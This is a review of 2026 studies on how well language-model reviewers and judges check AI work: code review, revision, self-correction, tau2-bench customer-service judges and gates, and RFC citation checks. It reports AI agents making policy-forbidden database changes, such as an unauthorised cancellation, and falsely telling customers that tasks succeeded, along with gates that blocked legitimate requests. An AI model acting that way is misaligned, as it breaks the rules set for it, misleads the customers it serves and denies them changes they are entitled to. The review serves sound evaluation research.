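Repeated voting can help with other tasks. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* that repeated voting made models better at checking long research reports and coding sessions against individual criteria, though each extra vote helped less than the one before.

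Combining different models was somewhat more useful for circuits. Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 219 modules and were right about 217 of them, which would leave the other nine to be checked by simulation. A majority vote of three models from different companies reached 98.2% accuracy, but only when Mahmud picked the best trio after seeing the results. When Mahmud chose the trio using some of the designs and tested it on others, it only matched the best single model.

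### Running the code

Jin and Chen suggest testing a rejection by running both the submitted program and the reviewer's proposed fix. If the two behave alike, or only the fix fails, their system overturns the rejection. On HumanEval, this cut the average false rejection rate from 55% to 16%. In the replication, it cut the rate across the Python benchmarks from 12.5% to 8.6%, but the share of faulty programs accepted rose from 0.8% to 1.2%.

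A reviewer that is allowed to run code may not run the program it is reviewing. The replication also tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using the model GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct. It ran commands in 171 of its reviews, and in 168 of those it ran only its own rewritten version of the program. Those runs could show whether the rewrite worked, but not whether the submitted program was faulty.

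In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of giving reviewers different kinds of evidence. GPT-5.4 wrote the code changes, and older or smaller models reviewed them. In a preliminary set of 32 changes, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the faulty ones when it saw just the code, and rejected almost none of the good ones. When given an organised but unchecked list of the requirements and of work that might be missing, it caught 91% of the faulty changes but also rejected 86% of the good ones, so its informedness fell from roughly 0.27 to 0.05.

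On 122 other changes, GPT-4.1 and another reviewer made no errors when they could see the results of the project's official tests. Those same tests had determined which changes counted as correct, so this shows only that the reviewers could use a decisive check when they had one. Guo and colleagues also built a system that used automatically generated tests and other automatic checks, and passed unresolved cases to a model. It caught 76% of the faulty changes but also rejected 66% of the good ones.

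## Reviewers whose objections lead to rework

The experiments by Mahmud and by Jin and Chen ended with the reviewer's verdict. In many AI systems, the reviewer also sends rejected work back to the model that wrote it, the author, which reads the objection and tries again. The reviewer may be a different model or the same one with a different prompt. A false rejection then takes extra time, but it makes the final answer worse only if the author gives up a correct answer because of it.

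A rejection can have four outcomes:

| First answer | Revised answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Repair |
| Correct | Wrong | Damage |
| Either | The same | No change |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | Miscorrection |

Only repairs and damage change the accuracy. Suppose the author gets a share *a* of its first answers right, and that review repairs a share *r* of the wrong answers and damages a share *d* of the correct ones. Accuracy then changes by

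(1 − a)r − ad.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses this formula to explain why revision with the same values of *r* and *d* can help a weak author and hurt a strong one. An author that is right half the time gains whenever *r* is greater than *d*. An author that is right 90% of the time gains only if *r* is more than nine times *d*, because it has nine correct answers that revision could damage for each wrong one that revision could repair.

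### One author, three reviewers

In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) gave three reviewers the same 100 answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the answers and got 52 right on its own. The reviewers were Flash-Lite itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They didn't see the correct answers, and the author model could revise only once. All the answers were numbers, so a program could grade them.

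| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Correct answers rejected (of 52) | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| No change to a wrong answer | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| No change to a correct answer | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

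The 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b was statistically significant, but the 6-point gain from self-review and the difference between the two gains were not. This is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b helped this author, but only weak evidence that it helped more than self-review did.

Self-review and gpt-oss-20b had almost the same informedness (0.51 and 0.54), but their precision differed much more (69% and 96%). Tanveer concludes that precision should matter more than catch rate when choosing a reviewer. But gpt-oss-20b also led to more repairs despite rejecting fewer wrong answers. Its objections may have been more useful, or the errors it caught may have been easier to fix.

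Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't show that a stronger reviewer did better. Tanveer describes gpt-oss-20b as "mid-tier" but doesn't report how many of the problems it could solve, so it may not have been more capable than the author. Llama was clearly less capable, since it could solve almost none of the problems. It often restated the author's reasoning and approved it, in one case endorsing an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133. Using Llama as the reviewer doubled the number of tokens and changed none of the final answers.

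The results come from one author model and one reviewer prompt. A provider's usage limit forced Tanveer to show the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. The limit still cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, which Tanveer counted as acceptances. Counting them this way can only have lowered the model's catch rate, but it may also have understated its false rejection rate. If all 16 would have been false rejections, which is unlikely, the model would have rejected 17 of the 52 correct answers, about as many as self-review did.

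### Why self-review did little damage

Flash-Lite rejected 18 of its own correct answers but then kept 15 of them. The three it changed became wrong, because each problem had only one correct number. In one of these, Flash-Lite objected that its solution had assumed 17 sets of three points would give 17 different circles, and it changed its answer from the correct 17 to 7.

If it had changed all 18 answers, its final accuracy would have been 43%, below the 52% it achieved without review. Tanveer calls an author's tendency not to revise "revision inertia" and warns that it can hide a poor reviewer by keeping the rate of damage low.

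However, Flash-Lite changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that its review had rejected (78%), but only 3 of the 18 correct ones (17%). In effect, it filtered out most of the mistaken objections. It may have recognised that they were mistaken, or it may have simply solved the problems again and reached the same answer on those it could solve reliably.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Tao, Friedland and colleagues asked five models to reconsider their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions, and none did significantly better than when it answered the questions again from scratch.

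### Claude and Codex review each other

If the reviewer makes the changes itself, the author can't ignore a bad objection. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this arrangement on 116 medium and hard programming puzzles, using Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The reviewer read the problem and the author's program but couldn't run any code. It then had to submit either the original program or its own corrected version as the final answer.

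| Author | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | n/a | n/a | 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Codex | None | n/a | n/a | 71.6% |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |

Codex's reviews made Claude's work worse, but Codex was the weaker programmer on these puzzles. Claude, the more capable reviewer, helped a great deal. Zuodong Xiang, one of the researchers, concluded in LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026): "You always want a more capable model to review your work."

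The results support that advice only in part. Codex gained 13 points from reviewing its own programs, without a stronger model. Claude working alone did at least as well as any arrangement with a review, and it cost $0.23 per puzzle, compared with $0.44 when Codex wrote the program and Claude reviewed it. On these puzzles, someone with access to both models would do best to let Claude write the program and skip the review.

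Few of Claude's programs needed fixing, which can explain much of the harm Codex did. Codex broke 7% of its own working programs and 12% of Claude's, a difference that could be due to chance. Even at the 7% rate, it would have broken about eight of Claude's 106 working programs, and it would have had to fix eight of the ten failing ones to break even.

Xiang and colleagues also read some of the programs and found that Codex tended to discard the author's approach and start again, while Claude more often corrected one detail. In one case, Codex replaced a working program for finding medians with one built on a different data structure, and the new version failed the tests. The researchers didn't count how often each model rewrote a program, but the habit resembles Codex's rewrites in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*.

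The prompt may have encouraged rewriting. It told the reviewer to look for inefficiencies as well as bugs, and didn't require it to decide separately whether the program needed changes. Some of the fixes had little to do with programming. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading Codex's program.

Review may be less useful on harder material. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models reviewed one another's implementations of software requests, and none had an informedness above 0.15. The lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations, and the strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

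### Getting the author to use good criticism

An author that resists bad objections may resist good ones too. *Precise but Uncoupled* measured both kinds of resistance on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In one arrangement, a dedicated reviewer sent its objections to the model solving the problem. In the other, three copies of the model discussed an answer and all had to approve it before submitting it.

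| | Dedicated reviewer | Group discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of criticism | 86% | 64% |
| Useful criticism that changed the answer | 34% | 94% |
| Useful criticism that led to a repair | 5% | 29% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

Both arrangements beat the 78.8% reached by a single model that could retry after a failed answer. The group did better despite less precise criticism because it acted on much more of that criticism. Tanveer's advice to put precision first therefore doesn't hold for every arrangement. The group also used about 50% more tokens, and most of its advantage came from better first submissions rather than from recovering after a failed one.

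The researchers then tried to make the solver give more weight to the dedicated reviewer. When they required it to acknowledge each objection, useful criticism changed the answer only 18% of the time, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge an objection and then submit the same answer.

Putting the criticism directly into the text the solver was working from raised accuracy to 86.3%. Yet useful criticism changed the answer only 23% of the time, still less often than in the original arrangement. How often the solver acts on useful criticism evidently matters, but it doesn't determine accuracy by itself. The ranking of the arrangements also changed in a smaller test with another model family.

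### Self-review without new evidence

According to Tanveer's summary, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback didn't improve and often did worse. Zhang later compared first and revised answers from 29 open-weight models in 82 combinations of model and test. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the combinations but raised it by more than 25 points in a few others.

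One of the losses occurred because the author was usually right to begin with. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 89% of a set of yes-or-no reading questions. When it reconsidered its answers, it corrected 35% of the wrong ones and changed only 5% of the right ones to wrong. That meant 122 answers corrected and 159 made wrong, so its accuracy fell by about one point.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested self-correction and debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and answer again. When models changed their answers, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong, depending on the model, test and method. By the same measure, 74% of the answers Flash-Lite changed after self-review in Tanveer's experiment were wrong, as were 50% of those it changed after review by gpt-oss-20b.

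Those figures make the harm look worse than it is, because Nilayam and colleagues count any changed answer as a "detection", and many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another. When GPT-4.1 debated hard competition problems, 84% of its changed answers were wrong, but its accuracy rose from 37% to 45%.

Debate did hurt the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, whose accuracy on school mathematics fell from 42% to 33%. The paper reports that fewer than 2% of all changes replaced a correct answer. Given how often Llama changed its answers, that would lower its accuracy by only about one percentage point. Either the share was higher for this model, or something else lowered its score, such as answers that the grading program couldn't read.

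People seem to gain more than models from reconsidering their answers. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, human annotators improved from 83% to 88% on the mathematics questions, while the five models changed by less than two points in either direction. When guessing the rating that went with a film review, the people improved and all five models got worse. The main test used models from 2024 and early 2025, but two GPT-5 models showed the same pattern.

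Greater ability helped when the models revised other models' answers to the mathematics questions. Only DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the five, was broadly useful as a reviser, and it helped most when a much weaker model had written the original answer.

Models do much better when they can gather new evidence. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten AI agents that carried out tasks by typing commands into a computer and could test their own work. When an agent's checks reported an error, the work was faulty 93% of the time. The checks found 61% of the faulty solutions, and the agents repaired about half of those.

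On average, accuracy rose by 25 points between an agent's first complete solution and its final one. Some of that gain may come from work the agents would have done without checking. Passing the checks was also weak evidence of success, since only 52% of solutions that passed were correct.

### More rounds of review

If one review misses faults, a second may find some of them. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The reviewer listed its findings and asked questions, another copy of the model answered them, and the reviewer then reviewed the work again. Nobody revised the work between rounds.

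After one round, the reviewer had found an average of 2.6 of the five planted errors and reported 5.2 false ones. After two rounds, it had found 3.0 and reported 8.5 false ones. The second round produced about nine false findings for each new real one. A second review that started from scratch, without the questions and answers, found slightly more of the planted errors but added more false findings.

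Song suggests that a reviewer asked to find new errors will invent some once it has found the obvious ones. In early trials, the reviewer also began to criticise the answers to its questions instead of the work itself. But some of the "false" findings may have been real, because the scoring counted only the planted errors as real.

*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026), a paper mainly about whether models have memorised benchmark answers, describes a small trial in which a separate check of each finding failed to remove the false ones. A second copy of Claude read the reviewer's findings and reasons, and confirmed all 15 findings. A third copy, acting as a director, then accepted them all. Judging by the paper's accuracy score, only about five matched planted errors. The trial shows that such a check can fail completely, but it covered only three pieces of work, too few to show how often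 that happens.

A different model may be a better choice for a second review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of the same 30 pieces of work, all written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the planted errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. The comparison also didn't count false findings, which someone would have to check.

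The data behind this comparison also have problems. Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the model's original output. Song also excluded one set of reviews because a script that created the files already contained most of the findings. The later paper does not rely on the conclusions of Song's earlier papers, including the one on repeated rounds.

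## Language-model judges compared with a rule and a lookup

A few lines of ordinary code can find some faults. Two studies from November 2026 compared language-model judges with such checks. One used a rule about when a customer-service agent should change a database, and the other used a lookup in the official index of internet standards.

Neither study measured how well the judges could do the work they reviewed. "More capable" here means only that a judge was a newer or generally stronger model than another. All the judges could read a conversation or a document, unlike the rule and the lookup.

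### A forbidden cancellation

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) used tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks introduced in *τ²-Bench* (2025). In the airline and retail tasks, an AI agent talks to a customer played by another model and can read or change the company's database. A policy document sets out which changes the company allows. Im calls each conversation an episode.

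In one episode, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation. The policy doesn't allow this, but the agent cancels the reservation anyway, and the conversation ends politely. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as the judge, reads the conversation and passes it.

The episode failed the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with an answer key. A real company has no answer key for its customers' conversations, so it might use a judge instead.

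Im's rule needs only two facts: whether the task called for a change to the database, and whether the agent made one.

| | Agent made a change | Agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| Task called for a change | Pass | Reject (missed action) |
| Task called for no change | Reject (forbidden change) | Pass |

The rule therefore rejects the cancellation. It doesn't check what the change was, so it would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation.

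Im ran 90 tasks 24 times each, for 2,160 episodes, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. When the GPT-4.1 mini judge reviewed the same episode twice, it repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, so asking it again would have changed little, as with the repeated votes in Mahmud's test. But it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark rejected.

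### Eleven forbidden changes

To find out which verdicts were right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the automatic verdicts. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database. They judged 55 episodes correct on all three. In 53, the agent had made a database change it shouldn't have made, made one wrongly, or failed to make one. Eleven of these faults were forbidden changes like the cancellation.

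| Reviewer | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Database faults caught (of 53) | Fully correct episodes rejected (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| Rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 40 | 9 |

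The judges in the table read whole conversations. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini read shortened versions and passed all 11 forbidden changes. Giving it the full text barely changed its verdicts, so missing text doesn't explain its leniency.

Without the policy document, GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, was clearly a better judge than GPT-4.1 mini. Im estimates that across all 2,160 episodes, Sol would agree 74% of the time with the human labels on whether the agent handled the task correctly. The figure is 60% for GPT-4.1 mini, 77% for the rule and 82% for the benchmark's scoring. These estimates are weighted because Im chose the 120 episodes partly to cover different patterns of disagreement, so the raw counts in the table don't show how common each error would be in practice.

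### A stronger judge with the policy document

Sol had to judge a forbidden cancellation without knowing the rules that forbade it. When given the policy document, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but rejected 40 of the 55 fully correct episodes. Its informedness in separating the 53 database faults from the 55 fully correct episodes fell from 0.44 to 0.23. The document made little difference to the two weaker judges, which still passed nearly everything.

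Im doesn't break down Sol's reasons for the 40 rejections. Some may reflect a stricter reading of the policy rather than invented violations. The two annotators initially agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of episodes. They then decided to judge compliance by the situation at the end of the conversation, so an agent that broke a rule and later corrected the violation still counted as compliant. Sol may have rejected some of those episodes for the earlier violation.

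Even so, Sol's verdicts with the policy matched the final compliance labels only 46% of the time. Calling every episode compliant would have matched them 69% of the time, and none of the other automatic reviewers beat that either. Policy compliance was the least reliable of the human labels, so this part of the study can't show which reviewer judges compliance best.

Extra guidance also had mixed effects in *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), which planted faults in the work of AI research agents and tested whether judges scored the original version higher. When the judges examined final reports one passage at a time, a list of scoring criteria raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 23% to 57%. On individual steps of the agents' work, however, the criteria lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 34% to 21%. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker judges couldn't apply the criteria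 reliably, but that can't explain Im's result, in which the strongest judge was the one that got worse.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but the definition of "forbidden" guaranteed that result. Im counted a change as forbidden only if the answer key called for no change and the human labels also marked the decision as wrong, and the rule rejects every change that the answer key didn't call for. The judges didn't have the answer key and had to work out from the conversation whether the agent should have acted.

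Im suggests that a company could supply the missing fact by specifying which types of request should lead to a change. This would work for requests that the company always refuses. But whether an airline should cancel a reservation can depend on the fare and the timing, so knowing that the customer asked for a cancellation isn't enough. A person or program would have to apply the policy to each request, which is much of what the agent is supposed to do.

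The rule also missed 29 of the 53 database faults. In 25 of those, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. Of the 42 database faults left after excluding the 11 forbidden changes, Sol without the policy caught 29 and the rule caught 13. Their strengths are different enough that using both might work better than either alone, but Im didn't test a combination.

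On whether the agent had handled the task correctly, the rule agreed with the human labels three percentage points more often than Sol did without the policy. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14 points in the rule's favour to 8 points in Sol's, which is too wide to show which is better or that they are equally good. The rule beat the GPT-4.1 judges on this measure by about 15 points, and those differences were statistically significant.

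The results may also depend on the people and models involved. Im and the second annotator worked for the same company, and all the judges were OpenAI models.

### Confident endings

Judges may pass failed episodes partly because agents describe their work with confidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 tau2-bench conversations by other agents, including 616 in which the agent wrongly claimed success. For example, an agent might tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database contained no refund.

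Five models judged a sample of these conversations, using several prompts. Advani measured how often a judge would find a randomly chosen false claim of success more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing would give 50%, and the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 64%. Giving the judges a full description of what the task required didn't improve on that. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 83%.

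The judges tended to rate failed conversations as more successful when the agent ended with a confident claim than when it admitted that it couldn't help. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 58% to 64%, so the ending wasn't the only cause of its errors.

The classifier also had an advantage, because it learned from labelled conversations on the same benchmark. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its score fell to about 67%. Combining the classifier with the best judge raised its score from 83% to 86%.

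Advani also reports that flagging a tenth of conversations would let the classifier find 72% of the false claims and the best judge 13%, but these figures aren't comparable. The precision figures published with them imply that false claims made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect reviewer that flagged a tenth of the judge's set could have found only about 22% of its false claims.

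### Safeguards that saw only part of the conversation

Im also tested safeguards, called gates, that reviewed changes before the agent made them. GPT-4.1 mini checked each proposed change against the policy and an extract from the conversation. In the strictest version, the agent could revise a rejected change a limited number of times before the system blocked the change and ended the conversation.

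Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. Adding gates didn't significantly reduce these rates. The strictest gates may have done harm when GPT-4.1 was the retail agent. By the rule's verdicts, 17 episodes were right without gates but wrong with them, and only four were the reverse. Im made enough comparisons that this difference could still be due to chance.

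Im traced two of the retail failures to the extract the reviewer received. The extract contained only the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages. If that exceeded 6,000 characters, the program kept only the last eight messages.

In one episode, a customer wanted to change an order, which the policy allowed only while the order was pending. The database result showed that the order was pending, but the status began at character 950, and the reviewer never saw it. The reviewer rejected the change five times, mostly on the grounds that nothing in the conversation confirmed the status, and the system then blocked a legitimate request.

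In the other episode, long database results pushed the customer's identity check out of the extract. The reviewer objected that the customer hadn't proved their identity, and after three rejections the agent gave up. The GPT-4.1 mini judge later passed both conversations, although neither customer had received the change they were entitled to.

The reviewer was a weaker model than the agent it checked, but a stronger one wouldn't have received the missing text either. About 59% of database results in the retail tasks were longer than 800 characters, compared with 28% in the airline tasks, so the cut could help explain why the gates did worse in retail. Im didn't rerun the experiment with complete extracts, so it's unclear how much of the difference the cut caused.

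### Testing citations of internet standards

Im's gates lost evidence by accident. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) deliberately removed information to test whether judges would notice a gap in an official record.

The comparison used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet standards and related material. A newer RFC can replace an older one, or update part of it while leaving it in force. The official index records both kinds of change, so a lookup in a complete index can identify every citation of a replaced document without a language model.

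Shah and colleagues selected 48 replacements. Their questions asked which document specified a particular subject on a particular date, and the judge had to review an answer that cited one RFC. There were four kinds of answer:

| Type of answer | Document cited | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | An old RFC, after its replacement | Reject |
| Control | The RFC that replaced it | Accept |
| Date control | The old RFC, on a date before its replacement | Accept |
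| Decoy | A different old RFC that a newer one updated but didn't replace | Accept |

The date controls show which judges object to old documents without checking the date. In a pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 faults but also wrongly objected to 43 of the 48 date controls. Adding two worked examples to its prompt cut these wrong objections to five.

Like the faults, the decoys cite an older document that sits next to a newer one on the same subject. This makes them harder to tell from faults, and it exposes judges that object to any document with a newer counterpart.

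In the main tests, the judge saw the title, date and abstract of both RFCs, without any sentence that stated the replacement. One pair, RFC 6312 and RFC 6342, had the same title and abstract and came out a month apart, which strongly suggests that the second replaced the first. Shah and colleagues counted a fault as caught only if the judge stated that the cited document had been replaced, not if it objected for some other reason.

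When the judges also received an accurate line from the index, three of them caught all 48 faults and Gemma 4 26B caught 47. The line also reduced false alarms on decoys to zero for every judge except Claude Opus 4.5, which still raised four. But the lookup alone would have caught all 48 faults with no false alarms, so the judges added nothing when the record was complete.

### Gaps in the official record

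Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record. For those 24 faults, the judge received a line describing the replaced document as "in force", along with the same titles, dates and abstracts as before. The table shows how many of the 24 faults each judge caught with no record and with four versions of the incomplete record.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Labelled as an unverified note | With a warning that the record is incomplete |
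|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did significantly worse with the "in force" line than with no record. Gemini had caught nearly everything from the texts, but with the line it caught almost none of the missing replacements, close to the lookup, which catches none. When the judges missed a fault, they nearly always passed the answer without reporting any problem, so someone reading their reviews would have seen no sign of the fault.

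Shah and colleagues repeated the test with another random set of deletions. Every judge again caught fewer faults, and Gemini's count fell from 22 to 4. Half of the second set was also in the first, so the two tests together cover 36 different replacements.

The line "no replacement recorded" was true, but it didn't restore the lost catches. A judge can evidently go wrong because of what a record leaves out, even if everything in it is correct.

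Shah and colleagues point out that trusting the record was still reasonable, because nothing in the prompt suggested that it might be incomplete. Worryingly, though, the judges gave no sign of detecting that the texts contradicted the record. In a follow-up, the researchers let them report such conflicts. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faults, but the other three judges each did so for three or fewer. Gemini seems to have detected many of the conflicts but passed the answers anyway when it had no way to report them.

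### What a warning restored

When warned that the record omitted some replacements, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again made about as many catches as they had without the record. Claude also returned to its earlier level, but it had lost only eight catches, too few for the recovery to be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Gemma recovered only five of the 13 catches it had lost.

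For the three judges that recovered, most of the false alarms came back too. These are the numbers of decoys, out of 48, that each judge wrongly described as replaced or not yet published:

| Judge | No record | "In force" | Labelled as an unverified note | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

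The record was correct for every decoy, so a judge that weighed it against the texts in each case had no good reason to raise more false alarms after the warning. The judges seem instead to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts.

The warning could still be worthwhile. Across all 48 faults, it raised Gemini's catches from 25 to 46, but it also led to six false alarms on 48 decoys. At these rates, the extra catches would outnumber the extra false alarms unless citations like the decoys were more than 3.5 times as common as citations of replaced documents.

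Another option would be to withhold the record from the judge and reject an answer if either the judge or the lookup flags it. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, but the results can be estimated from their figures. Gemini and the lookup would together catch 47 of the 48 faults. Gemma and the lookup would catch 37, compared with the 29 Gemma caught when it had the record and the warning. Each pair would raise six false alarms on the decoys.

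Some of the false alarms may not be mistakes by the judges. All four judges objected to a citation of RFC 6810, which RFC 8210 updates with a new version of the same protocol. The index lists RFC 6810 as still in force, but a reader could reasonably prefer RFC 8210.

Every decoy that the judges flagged without a record had nearly the same title as the newer document. The judges may have treated resemblance as evidence of replacement, which works fairly well for RFCs. When a replacement had a different title, Claude caught only 7 of 15 faults and Gemma only 2. Judges might therefore do worse on contracts, where an amendment can look nothing like the agreement it changes.

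### Limits of the record study

Shah and colleagues don't claim that language-model judges in general defer to records, and they can't say why these four did. A judge may have trusted the record, paid more attention to it because it was short and explicit, or taken it as part of the question. For the three judges that responded to the warning, its effect best fits the explanation that they trusted the record.

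The researchers also decline to rank the judges. In the pilot, Claude kept 10 of the 11 catches it had made from the texts, but in the main test it kept 9 of 17. Most of that difference came from which replacements they had deleted. They chose the deletions at random, whereas a real record might mostly lack recent changes or those from a particular publisher. The judges also read only titles, dates and abstracts.

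Four judges are too few to show whether larger models defer more. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, found that larger models were worse at resisting misleading legal sources, but those models were answering questions rather than reviewing answers.

A warning may also fail in other settings. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges shifted their scores towards earlier ones they had seen, and that a warning didn't reduce the overall effect.

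### False assurances and false alarms

The "in force" line gave the judges a reason to stop looking for a replacement. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found a similar pattern when models looked for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis program. Some notes falsely claimed that the code contained a safety check, and others that it lacked one. One false assurance cited a line as checking a number, when the line only returned an error value.

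False assurances reduced detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy on repaired code in any of the 11 model configurations. For one DeepSeek model, they raised accuracy from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

When asked to check each claim separately, that model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It seems to have failed during the audits mainly because it didn't check the claims, which Liu and Gao compare to people relying on an automated aid instead of checking for themselves.

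Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified didn't reliably help. It raised detection of flaws from 64% to 82% on the first set of code, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, and the second gain could be due to chance. It worked better to check the claims in a separate step and then show the model which ones the code contradicted. On 141 flawed functions from another new set, this raised detection from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. For a Qwen model, the same procedure raised detection from 78% to 84%, which could also be due to chance.

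## A fact-checking assistant that is more accurate than the people it helps

People who use an AI fact-checker can accept a claim without checking it, as the models did in Liu and Gao's audits. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) studied this with an assistant that was usually better at fact-checking than the people it advised. On sentences where the assistant was unsure, the evidence it had found helped people more reliably than its conclusions did.

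The test used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority view as correct.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Google had trained on fact-checks written by people. It checked a sentence in five steps:

1. It split the sentence into separate factual claims.
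2. It searched the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selected the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. It explained what the evidence showed about each claim and judged the claim.
5. It judged the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim was.

The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining answers that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 0.5 to 1.

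The AI was more accurate overall than the human raters, whether they were scored individually or by majority vote. It was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The raters, paid participants recruited through the website Prolific, averaged 75.1%. They could search the web but had no assistant. Five or six of them rated each sentence, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to an appendix.

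### Routing by confidence

When the AI's confidence was low, its accuracy fell much further than people's did. Jain and colleagues used this to divide the work:

1. The AI rates every sentence and reports its confidence.
2. If its confidence is above a chosen threshold, its verdict stands.
3. If not, several people rate the sentence, and their majority vote replaces the AI's verdict.

With a threshold of 0.62, people decided 280 of the sentences. The accuracy in the first row below follows from the other figures.

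| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI alone | With routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 92% (AI's verdict) |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% (people's vote) |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 89.3% |

The gain from routing equals the share of sentences that go to people multiplied by their accuracy advantage over the AI on those sentences. Here that is 14.6% of 10.8 percentage points, or about 1.6 points, which is about 30 more correct verdicts. Routing can't correct the AI's confident errors, which made up about 125 of its 236 errors.

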